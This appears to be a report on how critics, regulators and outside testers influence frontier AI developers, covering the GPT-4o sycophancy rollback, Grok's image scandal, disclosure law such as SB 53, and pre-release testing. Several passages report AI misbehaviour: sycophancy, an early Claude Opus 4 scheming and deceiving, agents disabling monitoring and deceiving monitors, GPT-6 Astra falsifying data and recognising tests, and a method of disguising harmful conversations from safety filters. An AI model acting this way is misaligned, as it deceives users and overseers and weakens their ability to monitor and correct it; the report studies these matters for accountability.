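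So the public complaints confirmed a doubt that already existed inside the company and gave it far more weight. Testers could offer only a feeling before the launch, but afterwards the evidence was visible to a public that, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, included 500 million weekly ChatGPT users. OpenAI says it was following internal signals as well as user feedback that weekend, so the complaints may not have been decisive. But they came early, and OpenAI could easily act on them because the previous version still existed.

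The episode also changed OpenAI's stated plans for later launches. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let some volunteers try certain models before launch, and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when the metrics looked good. This would have given the testers who had doubts in April more power than they had.

Users had also helped cause the fault. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The users in the A/B test liked the result too. A developer that relies only on its users' immediate reactions can therefore end up with a model they later complain about.

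In August 2025, users again put pressure on OpenAI, this time to restore GPT-4o, which it had removed from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Many users objected to the removal, some because they missed the older model's warmth, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. The objections had little to do with safety, and if anything they favoured a model with a reputation for flattery. Users have leverage over what a developer offers, but safety critics can count on it only when users want the same thing.

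### Grok's image editing

From 29 December 2025, X made it easy for users to alter photos of real people, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Reuters reported a "mass digital undressing spree", and governments acted within days. India sent X a formal notice on 2 January, and Malaysia's communications regulator said the next day that it would open an investigation. Ofcom (2026) contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain what it had done to protect British users. *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) quotes Elon Musk, who owns X, dismissing attempts to stop the images as an "excuse for censorship".

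On 9 January, the day of Ofcom's deadline, Grok's developer xAI limited the image tools on X to paying subscribers. This made abuse less convenient and easier to trace, but the tools still worked. Lawfare reported that Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. On 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation, which could end in a fine of up to 10% of X's worldwide revenue. Andrews reports in *Pressure on Grok mounts after UK speeds up sexual deepfake ban* that California's attorney general opened another investigation and that X made further changes shortly afterwards. Tech Policy Press' *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok Undressing Controversy* records X's announcement on 14 January that Grok would no longer edit images of real people in revealing clothing.

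Public exposure came first, followed by regulators' questions, a weak restriction, formal investigations and blocks, and finally a stronger restriction. This order suggests that bad publicity alone would have achieved less, since Musk was still mocking the complaints after the story had spread worldwide. It doesn't show which regulator mattered most, because several acted within the same few days.

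Critics needed only individual examples to prompt the investigations, because a regulator can start investigating without knowing how many illegal images exist. The large counts appeared on 22 January, a week after the stronger restriction. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that Grok had posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the total at just over three million, including images of men and children.

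The regulators also got results long before they reached any verdict. In October 2026, Ofcom announced in *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* that it had gathered its evidence and would now decide whether X had broken the law. The European Commission's investigation was still open in December. Ofcom had no power to investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app, because British law did not cover it, but it reported that xAI restricted images of real people there as well after discussions with the regulator. That is Ofcom's own account of its influence, and xAI may have wanted one policy for both services anyway.

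The restrictions were also incomplete. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. xAI narrowed what Grok and its image tools would do but never withdrew them altogether, as one would expect from the earlier arithmetic on staged releases.

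### Two appeals to stop

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter drew wide attention and started a public argument, but no leading developer paused. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* concluded that the letter "had no impact on the pace of the industry".

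The institute tried again on 22 October 2025 with a more ambitious demand. The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that can outsmart humans) until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories at the launch, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported that the number later passed 50,000. The signatories included five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time, and public figures from the left and the right. A year later the leading companies were still training and releasing new models.

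Few of these people had inside access, but they did have standing. A list of signatures shows that many serious people are worried, but it gives a developer no new facts about the model it plans to release next month, and the developer can ignore it without consequence. The appeals may have had slower effects on legislators, public opinion, or the companies' own employees, some of whom signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". Those effects are hard to trace, and The Decoder's verdict covered only the industry's pace.

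### Why visible faults get fixed first

Sceptics can check a visible fault for themselves, without having to trust the critic. If a chatbot misbehaves in one attempt out of five, a journalist who tries ten times has about an 89% chance of seeing it happen at least once, since the chance of ten clean attempts is 0.8^10, or about 11%. The developer's engineers can quickly repeat the same test.

Nobody can repeat a forecast in this way. One expert might put the chance of an AI catastrophe over the next ten years at 10%, and another at 0.1%. If the risk is spread evenly, the first would give each year about a 99% chance of passing without a catastrophe, and the second about 99.99%. A year without one is therefore almost no help in deciding between them, even though their estimates differ by a factor of 100. A developer that prefers the lower figure can keep preferring it for years without being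 proved wrong.

The cost of the remedy matters at least as much. If restoring an old version of a chatbot costs a developer $1 million, critics who can threaten it with slightly more than that in lost subscriptions will succeed even if the developer sees no danger. But if a six-month pause would cost $5 billion, and the developer would bear $2 billion of the loss from a disaster, it would not pause even if it were certain of the disaster, unless outsiders could add another $3 billion in penalties. These figures are invented, but a real pause, unlike restoring a chatbot, could also make the developer lose ground to rivals that carry on. The signatories of an open letter can't promise a developer that its competitors will stop.

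The law also favours complaints about harm that has already happened. Ofcom could act within days because sharing intimate images without consent was already illegal in Britain. Training a model that might one day escape human control was not an offence.

The Grok case allows a partial comparison of the effects of a warning and a visible harm. Before the scandal, according to Lawfare, technical experts and civil society groups told the White House that Grok's protections fell below industry norms and made it a poor choice for government work. The federal government kept using it. The comparison is only partial because these critics were addressing a customer, not xAI, and their concern was wider than photo editing. But they had correctly identified weak safeguards, which xAI tightened only after the images had spread.

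The forecasts may still be right, and the visible faults may not be the serious ones. A developer can withdraw a flattering chatbot in a day, but it cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. If that model helps people make biological weapons, the first visible proof of the mistake will come too late. Critics of severe risks therefore need evidence before the harm occurs. One way to get it is to show, safely and repeatably, that a model has the dangerous ability. For an unreleased model, they can do that only if the developer gives them access or shares its findings.

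## Disclosure by choice and by law

Developers have long published system cards and safety frameworks by choice, and since January 2026 California has required the largest of them to publish both. A well-known economic theory of when companies voluntarily reveal unflattering facts predicts more openness than AI developers have shown.

### Why silence should give bad news away

In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why a seller should find it hard to hide poor quality by keeping quiet. Suppose that companies' models have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that each company knows its own score. It can prove the score or say nothing, but it can't lie. Customers pay according to the score they expect.

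If every company stays silent, customers expect the average score, 50, so companies that score above 50 gain by publishing. Once they do, customers know that the silent companies all score below 50 and expect an average of 25 from them, which gives companies between 25 and 50 a reason to publish too. This continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this process unravelling, and it can happen without a law as long as customers assume the worst about companies that stay silent.

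Publishing usually costs something, though. It takes staff time, it may help rivals, and it gives lawyers something to quote. Let the cost be 10 points, and let t be the score at which a company is indifferent between publishing and silence. By publishing, that company gets t − 10. By staying silent it gets the average score of all silent companies, which run from 0 to t, so the average is t/2. Therefore

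t − 10 = t/2

and t is 20. Companies below 20 stay silent and the rest publish. A company at 30 gets 20 by publishing and would get only 10 by keeping quiet. A company at 15 would get 5 by publishing, so it takes the 10. Doubling the cost to 20 points doubles the threshold to 40, and at a cost of 50 or more nobody publishes at all.

The theory also assumes that customers notice when a company discloses nothing. Suppose half of them don't, and treat a silent company as an average one, worth 50. The threshold for disclosure then rises from 20 to about 47, so nearly half of the companies stay silent. Critics without inside access can reduce this silence by pointing out that a safety report is missing, which makes some inattentive customers sceptical.

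A harder problem is that customers may not pay for safety. Someone who buys a coding model wants it to write good code, and doesn't bear the loss if it also helps a stranger break into a hospital's network. A developer that stays silent about that danger may therefore lose few sales, even if everyone notices the silence and draws the right conclusion.

### Hiding among companies that never ran the test

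Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that a company may also stay silent when outsiders don't know whether it has anything to reveal. Suppose publishing is free but only half of the companies, chosen at random, have tested their models. A silent company may have a bad result or no result.

The silent companies then fall into two groups. Untested companies make up half of all companies and have an average score of 50. Tested companies with scores below t make up t/200 of all companies and have an average of t/2. A tested company is indifferent when its own score equals the average of everyone who is silent:

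(0.5 × 50 + t/200 × t/2) / (0.5 + t/200) = t

This gives a t of about 41. A company that has tested its model and scored 35 withholds the result, and customers assume the model would score about 41. About 29% of the silent companies are withholding a score, but outsiders can't tell which ones.

If 90% of the companies test their models, the threshold falls to about 24, and if all of them do and outsiders know it, unravelling returns. So requiring every developer to run a test can expose bad results even if publishing them is voluntary. Requiring developers to state which tests they ran would also help. Dye assumes that untested companies did not avoid testing on purpose, but a firm could choose to stay untested, as Ezell and Bucknall warn.

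AI developers leave many such gaps in what they disclose. One of the main doubts about a model's test results is whether its training data included the test questions, which can inflate its scores. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that none of the 13 companies it scored adequately disclosed this overlap. Readers can't tell whether a company measured the overlap and disliked the result or never measured it.

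### What developers have published by choice

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on their disclosure of 100 kinds of information, from training data to whether outsiders tested the model before release. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and the French developer Mistral 37.

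Much of this fall may come from changes to the questions. Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged and wrote 55 new ones. They also made several stricter because companies had been earning points for useless statements. Companies' willingness to take part is better evidence of a retreat. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. The researchers had contacted more companies, but the number that agreed still fell from 14 to 7. One company that declined said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

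Some companies also stopped publishing information they had previously published. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, although it scored near the top of the table.

The index worked better in 2024, when its researchers asked companies to report to them directly and the companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The researchers had no legal power and got this information by asking for it and publishing a ranking. But a company that dislikes its rank can decline to take part the next time, and Anthropic and Mistral, which both submitted reports in 2024, did not submit them in 2025.

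The three highest scorers in 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. This is roughly what the theory predicts, since a bank buying an AI system can ask questions and choose another supplier if it gets no answers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to earn a high one. The index measures openness, though, so a company could score well by describing a dangerous model in detail.

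Two launches in 2025 drew criticism for what the developer had not published. One was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released to the public as experimental on 25 March. Google published the first model card (another name for a system card) for it on 16 April. Critics complained that the card was late and lacked detail, and in August some 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking commitments it had made to governments at a summit in Seoul the year before. Google said that the early release had been experimental and that fuller documentation would follow, which it did.

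xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without any system card. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the company in public, which was unusual among competitors, and xAI published a card on 20 August, six weeks after the launch. If customers had treated silence as Grossman and Milgrom expected, those six weeks would have been expensive. xAI apparently did not expect them to be.

In both cases the critics probably sped up or improved the documentation, but the model stayed on sale while they waited for it. xAI published model cards for its next models, Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1, around the time of launch. By then it had also signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, so the change can't be credited to the critics alone.

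### What three sets of rules require

Governments have since made some of this disclosure compulsory. California's SB 53 applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It covers catastrophic risks, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as a third state with a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

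Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the duties it covers under the EU's AI Act are binding. A developer that signs and follows the code has a recognised way to show that it complies with them.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
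| What developers disclose | Safety framework, a report on each new model, risks from internal use, critical safety incidents | Safety framework, a report on each new model, safety incidents | Safety framework, a detailed risk report on each of the most capable models, serious incidents |
| To whom | The public, but internal-use risks and incidents go confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services | The public, but incidents go to the state | The EU's AI Office, with summaries for the public where they are needed to manage the risk |
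| When | Model report before or at release, internal-use summaries normally every three months, incidents within 15 days | Model report before or at release, incidents within 72 hours | Model report before release, with a short extension in some cases, incidents within 2 to 15 days |
| Who checks | Nobody routinely checks the model reports; the attorney general can sue | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general can sue | The AI Office, which can demand more information |
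| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under the European arrangement, the AI Office should receive the developer's full case for releasing a model before the model goes on sale, while an academic or journalist may see only a summary. California's public report summarizes the developer's risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A developer can put all this in its system card. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

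Under SB 53, a large developer that launched a new model today with no safety report, as xAI did with Grok 4, would break the law if the model was above the computing threshold. But the law leaves the content of these disclosures largely to the company. A framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards and the use of third parties. The company could choose weak thresholds and still comply, as long as it followed them.

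The other weakness is that both American laws let a developer publish its report at launch, so critics get no chance to object first. The EU's AI Office gets the report earlier, but outside critics don't. Critics can still use these reports to argue about later stages of a release or about the next model. The duty to publish could also affect a launch beforehand, if staff fix a problem to avoid having to disclose it, but outsiders would rarely know about the change.

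SB 53's public reports also depend on deployment, which the law defines as making a model available to a third party. A developer can use a model internally for months without publishing anything about it, but it must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from that use, normally every three months. The state can therefore learn early about risks from internal use, which most critics don't see, but only if the developer has recognised them.

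In 2024, Kolt and colleagues proposed that developers give governments commercially sensitive details of training runs, and give other developers and independent experts their findings on risks and safeguards, including near misses. Developers would get their rivals' findings only if they contributed their own. California does not give other developers or independent experts this kind of separate access, so an outside biologist who could judge a worrying result has to work from the same summary as the public.

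Better summaries would be of limited help. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone cannot establish trust, because many of the important details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. They favour audits, which the Californian bill originally required from 2030. Legislators dropped that requirement, among others, to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Illinois has since adopted an audit requirement.

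### What the fine adds to the decision

The developer in the earlier decision rule gains $100 million by releasing now and expects to lose $20 million from a possible accident. If the launch broke the developer's own safety framework, and the developer were certain to pay the maximum SB 53 penalty for one violation, then C, the penalty for ignoring outsiders, would be $1 million. The expected cost of releasing would rise from $20 million to $21 million, and the developer would still release.

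With the fine, critics have to convince this developer that the chance of an accident is above 4.95% instead of 5%. The fine alone would stop the launch only if the company expected to pay it for more than 80 separate violations. Even the cheaper option from the earlier example, a launch to vetted customers only, would require more than 15.

The fine makes more sense as a reason to publish. If an honest report costs $300,000 to prepare, a developer that thinks only about money will publish if it sees more than a 30% chance of being fined $1 million for not publishing. So the size of the fine matters less than whether anyone is checking. The cost of being caught also includes whatever customers and investors do after a finding that the company broke its word, which could easily exceed the fine.

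A European fine could affect the decision to launch. For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine of 3% is $600 million. The developer in the example would hold the model back if it saw more than about a 13% chance of paying that much. Regulators seldom impose the maximum on a first offender, so the real threat is smaller, but unlike the Californian fine, it is of the same order as the gain from releasing.

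### SB 53's first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, before its official reporting system was ready. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, a guide for company lawyers, noted that the Office of Emergency Services was giving developers contact details until it released the system. Outsiders can't easily tell how well reporting has gone since, because SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from California's public records law. The office's first public account is due from January 2027 and will contain only anonymous, combined figures.

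The best-known AI incident of the year, the OpenAI hack, appears to have fallen outside SB 53's reporting duty. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover the hack, which Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53.

The legal definitions help explain the gap. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. A model deceiving its developer can count without any injury, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could argue about whether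 OpenAI's agents met that description, and a reporting law meant to give early warning probably shouldn't depend on the answer.

By investigating, California learned of more losses of control than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says OpenAI told the attorney general's office about the 80 or so cited in the lawsuit.

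The law's first public test followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that it was the first model to reach the company's High level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then alleged that the launch had broken SB 53. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI's framework had promised special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project could find no sign that OpenAI had put them in place before the launch.

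OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous but said it had meant to require those safeguards only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had concluded from its tests and its Safety Advisory Group's assessment that the model lacked such autonomy, although it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on indirect tests.

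The critics answered both points. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project noted that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks on its own, and argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the launch. That last argument seems strong, because a company that interprets its own rule in the document announcing the release gives nobody a chance to object beforehand. It is much harder for outsiders to judge whether the new model really lacked long-range autonomy.

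The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December 2026 it had announced no penalty or finding over the allegation, and the complaint had no known effect on the release. The Midas Project could not take the matter further itself. Private parties cannot sue a developer for failing to meet these duties, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), though the law lets some employees who report dangers sue over retaliation.

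The critics got their evidence from public documents, which they could not have done if OpenAI had published nothing. But they were too late to affect the launch, and only one official could impose a penalty on their behalf. California now seems to want more than disclosure. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November the state recommended further legislation with safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers.

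### What restaurant grades changed

In 1998, Los Angeles County began a closely studied disclosure scheme that had restaurants display an A, B or C grade in the window, based on an official hygiene inspection. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie compared restaurants before and after, and reported in 2003 that inspection scores had risen and that restaurants' revenue had become more sensitive to hygiene. They also found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness had fallen by 20% compared with the rest of California.

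The last finding did not hold up when Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader repeated the analysis in 2019 with more and better data. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before the grades were introduced, so illness was bound to fall afterwards. It fell similarly in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

The grades therefore seem to have changed how restaurants handled inspections, and perhaps how clean they were, without clearly affecting how many people fell ill. Inspectors can also become lenient once a grade matters to a business. Ho had found earlier that nearly every restaurant in San Diego received an A, so the grades did little to help diners choose.

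Even this mixed result depended on conditions that AI disclosure lacks. Officials inspected the kitchens and graded every restaurant on one scale. Diners saw the card as they were deciding whether to go in, and they could choose the restaurant next door instead. Under SB 53, a developer assesses its own model against thresholds it chose and publishes the result in a long document that few customers will read. OpenAI's High level has no exact equivalent at Anthropic or Google, so even a careful buyer would struggle to compare the three developers.

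Los Angeles diners were also protecting their own health. Business customers who fear a data breach have a similar interest in an AI model's security, so disclosure is most likely to work there. It is much less likely to work for risks to strangers, unless a regulator or a court acts on their behalf.

### When a published promise becomes evidence

Disclosure can also affect a developer long after the launch. If a company publishes a promise and doesn't keep it, lawyers can argue that the promise deceived the people who relied on it. They don't need a law that sets a safety standard for AI, because they can use the company's own promise as the standard.

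SB 53 penalises a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, and it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about compliance with the framework. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. To win a case over a false safety claim, the state would therefore need to know what the company knew at the time. The system card alone won't show that, but the unredacted documents that developers have to keep might.

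General consumer law offers another route. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the company's safety and security promises deceptive, and contrasts them with its development of models that cheat on tasks and try to deceive their monitors. He also draws on OpenAI's disclosures, including its October report that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring.

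IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 for each violation. That is far less than SB 53's $1 million, but the total depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted one for every customer who saw a misleading statement, 40,000 customers would bring the penalty to $100 million, as much as the developer in the decision rule gains from its launch. A court might well count far fewer violations, or none. No judge has ruled on the claims, and OpenAI says California is singling it out over a problem that every major developer has found.

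Companies can protect themselves by promising less. A court is unlikely to punish a developer for saying it takes safety seriously, because the phrase is too vague to be false. A specific promise, such as not to launch a model above a stated threshold without a stated safeguard, is riskier for the company and much more useful to its critics. The more often lawsuits over specific promises succeed, the more reason companies have to write "as appropriate" instead. SB 53 only partly prevents this. A developer may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, which at least lets critics compare the two versions.

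## Outside testing before release

Outside testers can object to a model earlier than most critics, who have to wait for the safety report on launch day, because developers let them use it before the public can. These testers include companies such as Irregular, nonprofits such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, and two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Several have persuaded developers to fix a model or its safeguards, but none is publicly known to have stopped a major launch.

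### From invitation to decision

Outside testing usually starts with an invitation from the developer. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, says its members may bring in outsiders when they measure what a model can do and when they check its safeguards. Members do this "where appropriate", a phrase as loose as the wording of their safety frameworks. The developer also decides most of the details.

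| Stage | What the developer decides | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tester | Who gets the model | Credibility: people may doubt a tester who depends on the company for access |
| Choosing the version | Early or nearly final, with or without filters | Evidence: the findings may not apply to the model that goes on sale |
| Granting access | How many requests the tester can send, and whether the tester sees the model's reasoning or internal records | Evidence: the tester may miss a failure, or find one and be unable to explain it |
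| Setting dates | When testing starts and ends | Timing: the results may arrive after the company has arranged the launch |
| Agreeing on publication | What the tester may tell others, and when | Leverage: customers and regulators can't react to a finding they never hear about |
| Acting on the report | Whether to launch, repair or wait | Leverage: the company may accept the finding and launch anyway |

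Once the tester reports, the developer's staff may question the result, ask for more runs or change the model.

Testers can depend on developers in subtle ways. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR volunteered that working with unreleased models and using commercial ones without paying the full cost incentivize "a cordial relationship with AI companies", and that it otherwise takes no payment from them. Its openness counts in its favour.

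Some testers now publish the terms they work on. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, asks for versions without safety filters, chooses its own methods, and says in its public report if its access was inadequate. It also keeps some test questions secret. If a model did much better on the questions that others had seen, SecureBio would have reason to suspect that those questions were in the model's training data. The developer reads the report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but not bad results. These are good terms, but a developer that dislikes them can choose a less demanding tester.

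In August 2025, METR accepted a tighter condition, under which OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report on GPT-5 before publication. OpenAI had given METR sensitive information about the model, including its reasoning, so METR could learn more about GPT-5 than about earlier models.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In spring 2025 Anthropic gave Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found that the model schemed and deceived at high rates when deception would help it reach a goal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) quotes Apollo's conclusion: "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally". Apollo did not think this version was capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming.

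Anthropic replied in the same document that it had largely seen these problems itself. It attributed most of them to the early version being too willing to follow harmful instructions in its system prompt, which a business writes to direct the model before users interact with it. Anthropic had accidentally left out training data meant to prevent this. It trained the model further and launched a later version on 22 May. Fortune (2025) reported Apollo's advice two days later.

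Anthropic did not launch the version that Apollo had warned against, so in a narrow sense it took the advice. But developers rarely release early versions of a model, and Anthropic said it already knew about the fault. Apollo may have made the repair more urgent, or may only have confirmed that it was needed. The system card gives Apollo's results only for the early version, so readers had to rely on Anthropic's own tests to show that the repair had worked. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a tester's advice against deployment, which many companies would have kept to themselves.

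### Reviewing the tests for gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models called gpt-oss. Anyone could then retrain them, so testing the models as released would have been a poor measure of the danger. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers therefore retrained gpt-oss as an attacker might, in two ways, to stop it refusing harmful requests and to make it as capable as possible in a dangerous field.

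Repeating this work would have been expensive, so OpenAI asked outsiders (METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang) to review its methods and results. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, which also went to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. In its model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI counted 22 recommendations from all the reviewers and said it had acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. For example, it added training data on fixing failed laboratory experiments and a new test of that skill.

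The reviewers had good timing and reached the right committee, but their scope was narrow. OpenAI had asked METR for recommendations about drawing out dangerous abilities or adding tests, and only those the company could carry out within 14 business days. A recommendation to keep the weights private would have been out of scope, as would one to fix a serious flaw if the fix took two months.

After the changes, OpenAI concluded that even the retrained larger model fell short of its High danger level in biology and cybersecurity. At least one existing open model nearly matched it on most of the biology tests. The outside review made OpenAI's conclusion more credible but didn't change the decision to publish. If the retrained model had reached the High level, the review would have made that result harder to dismiss.

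### Repairs after government tests

CAISI had early access to ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product launched in July 2025 that could use websites on a person's behalf. It found two new security flaws that an attacker could have combined with another technique to take over a user's session. OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day. OpenAI also says CAISI used the early access to learn how the system worked and found the flaws later, when it tested the released product. The fix therefore protected users without changing the launch, although CAISI might have taken longer to find the flaws without early access.

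AISI worked on a different danger, the misuse of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 for biological weapons. From May 2025 it tried to get past OpenAI's safeguards and sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI let it see unreleased safeguards and the reasoning of the systems that monitor conversations, and switched off some protections so AISI could test the others separately. In response to the reports, the company made engineering fixes, changed its enforcement and trained its filters further.

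Government testers also examined the filters that Anthropic uses to block dangerous requests, including versions it had not yet deployed. They found a general way to disguise harmful conversations from the filters. Anthropic says it redesigned the safeguards to address the whole class of weakness instead of blocking only that method, which is a bigger change than developers usually make for a single finding.

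AISI described its work with both companies as voluntary. The institutes could not have ordered either company to make these changes, but they had specialists whom the companies respected, and they could show a working attack. These accounts come mostly from the companies and institutes involved, which all have reason to present the work as a success. They contain little about findings that a company chose not to act on.

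### How long testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, after allowing months for earlier ones. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the paper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Automation helps more with running thousands of prepared questions than with working out which questions to ask.

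METR had three weeks to test o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models launched that month. It could not see the models' internal reasoning, which it thought would have helped it interpret the results.

The periods for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September 2026, were shorter still. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days and that SecureBio got four, even after it had cut down its plans. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organisations, says in its standard that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside testers often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

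On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's highest danger level. OpenAI planned to involve government agencies and AI safety organisations, according to SiliconANGLE. The launch was 18 full working days away, so even a tester who started on the next working day would have had less than the 20 working days that the standard suggests.

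Apollo had access to Astra for three days and could send requests at high volume on two of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in one simulated research task the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. At that rate, if Apollo had done only 100 runs, it would have had about an 84% chance (0.9983^100) of seeing no falsified data.

Astra also often seemed to know it was being tested, a problem Apollo could not solve with more runs. Astra mentioned being tested in its written reasoning in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than elsewhere. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that it could infer little from the low rates of misbehaviour about Astra's alignment, meaning how far the model acts as its developers intend.

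Short tests can also understate what a model can do. Irregular tested Astra's hacking skills and reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI gave Astra up to 64 helper agents and found that it could break into a well-protected browser and operating system. Its first successful browser attack took 29 hours, and adapting the attack to the official version took another 12. The tests differed in more than length, so they don't show that a longer test would have changed Irregular's result. But OpenAI rated Astra at its highest danger level based on its own investigation, and a reader who had only Irregular's result might have thought the model less dangerous.

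Testers also need time to build their tests before the model arrives. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The network took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, and GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in just over five hours. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Once a model has passed the hardest test available, testers know the least it can do but not how much more it could do.

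### What OpenAI knew before it released Astra

Before release, AISI tested Astra for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker reaches victims by tampering with software they rely on. It gave the model difficult security exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated everything outside the exercise, so Astra could not harm anyone.

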